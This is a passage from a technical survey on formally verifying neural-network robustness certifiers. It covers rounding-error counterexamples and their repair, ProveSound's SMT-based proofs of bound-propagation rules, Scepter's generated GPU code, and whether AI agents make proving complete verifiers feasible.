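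An attacker who chooses the weights can exploit rounding errors much more effectively. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. This leaves $L$ unchanged but magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 at $\varepsilon=0.3$. For 24 of these, the search found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. With similar changes to the networks, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The Dafny theorem doesn't cover networks with biases, but extending it to them would not have helped, because it would still be a theorem about real numbers, where there are no rounding errors.

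The repair keeps $L$ and subtracts two allowances for rounding. If $\hat m$ is the lead that the computer actually calculates at the centre of the region, the new test is

$$\hat m-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{region}}>0.$$

The first allowance covers the difference between the calculated lead and the exact lead at the centre. $L$ limits how far the exact lead can fall elsewhere in the region, and the second allowance covers rounding there. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace the allowances, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent.

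The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. Before deployment, users can also run the network in double precision and measure some of the errors, which reduces the allowances. The table shows the percentage of test images certified and the time needed to compute the norms:

| Classifier | Verified certifier, ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements | Norms, verified certifier | Norms, new certifier |
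|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change, and the allowances grow with the size of the inputs. The norms take far less time because the new program multiplies matrices in ordinary double precision and adds a proven limit on the error. (It also ran on a newer laptop.)

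This speed came with a weaker guarantee about the code. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python that users have to trust, whereas the older program's code is verified. The newer theorem does account for the network's rounding, which the older one ignores.

### Proving the rules instead of the program

A third option is to verify the mathematical rules that a verifier uses. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated this for bound propagation. A designer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, which can express the DeepPoly method in 20 lines. Their tool, ProveSound, translates each rule into a query for the SMT solver Z3.

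Take the upper line around a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. In effect, ProveSound asks whether any numbers satisfy

$$l\le z\le u\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)>\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

No counterexample exists, so the rule is safe for every such ReLU in every network. If the designer forgot the $-l$ in the numerator, Z3 could return the counterexample $l=-1$, $u=1$, $z=1$, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the faulty upper bound is $\frac12$.

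The tool doesn't need a particular network, because it uses symbols to represent one neuron and the few others that the rule uses. It assumes that the earlier neurons' bounds are correct and proves that the new ones are too. Repeating this argument layer by layer covers networks of any depth. Width is limited, because the number of inputs to a weighted sum must have a set maximum. With a maximum of 2,048, DeepPoly's rule for weighted sums took about 15 minutes to prove, while its ReLU rule took 1.5 seconds. For rules with loops, the designer must also supply a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop.

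ProveSound proved the rules of several established methods, including CROWN. It can also prove a whole family of rules at once, such as every lower line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, from which α-CROWN chooses. It caught errors that the researchers had inserted at random to test it, but they do not report finding any in a released verifier.

These proofs do not cover the running code. A developer still has to program the rule, and small differences between the rule and the code matter. Singh and colleagues describe a ReLU as always active if $l\ge0$, but their printed code tests $l>0$. If $l$ and $u$ are both 0, the code reaches the formula for the upper line and divides 0 by 0. In floating point the result is "not a number", and testing whether it is at least 0.25 gives "false". A verifier that closed a branch whenever this test failed could therefore close one that contains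 a violation. The proofs also assume real arithmetic and do not cover branch and bound.

Generating the code from the rules avoids programming them by hand. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) does this with Scepter, which produces GPU programs from ConstraintFlow rules. Its DeepPoly programs ran on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, and handled a network with 13.6 million neurons. The team proved that specialising the code to a network's architecture does not change the bounds it computes in exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover GPU rounding or the rest of the code generator, so these must still be trusted.

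### Are complete verifiers too large to verify?

The usual objection to proving a complete verifier correct is the amount of work. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. A leading verifier combines bound propagation, branch and bound, support for many kinds of layers, GPU code and sometimes a commercial optimiser. Singh and colleagues consider tools like Dafny unsuitable for libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN, which are large and use programming techniques that are hard to reason about. Developers also add new methods for each year's competition, and each one could invalidate part of the proof.

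AI agents have weakened this argument. The estimate comes from a 2014 article about an operating system kernel, published long before agents could write proofs. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. Agents wrote both the code and the correctness proof for Philipp's SAT proof checker. Updating a proof after each code change may soon be routine.

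Both examples are much smaller than a complete verifier, and Murray left proving even his 2,000 lines of Python correct for future work. Some obstacles have little to do with labour. Outsiders cannot verify Gurobi without its source code. A theorem about a verifier that reads ONNX files needs a formal definition of what those files mean, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX lacks one. A checker that reads the same files has this problem too, but it can work without Gurobi and the GPU.

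Agents also make the certifying route more attractive. Vibecheck's developers built a competitive verifier in two months, and a team that can work that fast benefits from not having to prove each version correct. The same agents could write the proof that the checker is correct, which is a smaller task than proving the verifier correct.

A formally verified complete verifier may not exist yet. A basic one could split on ReLUs and solve the remaining linear programs in exact fractions. This looks feasible because the Imandra checker's proof already covers the splits and the evidence at the leaves. Such a verifier would probably be too slow for large networks, but developers could use it to test faster verifiers on small ones.

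### Letting the checker do more of the work

The two approaches can also be combined. A checker that computes bounds itself needs less information in the certificate. One that did the entire search would be a verified verifier and would need no certificate.

As a middle option, a checker could contain a verified bound computation, such as TorchLean's bound passes in Lean. The certificate would then need only the splits and perhaps the slopes. For the earlier example $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\frac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the certificate could be a single instruction to split the input at 0. However, the checker would reject some correct answers if its bounds were looser than the verifier's.

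ProveSound could help such a checker support new kinds of layers. Developers could require an automatic proof of each new rule before adding it to a trusted list like the one in Marabou's checker, though they would still have to verify the code that applies the rule.
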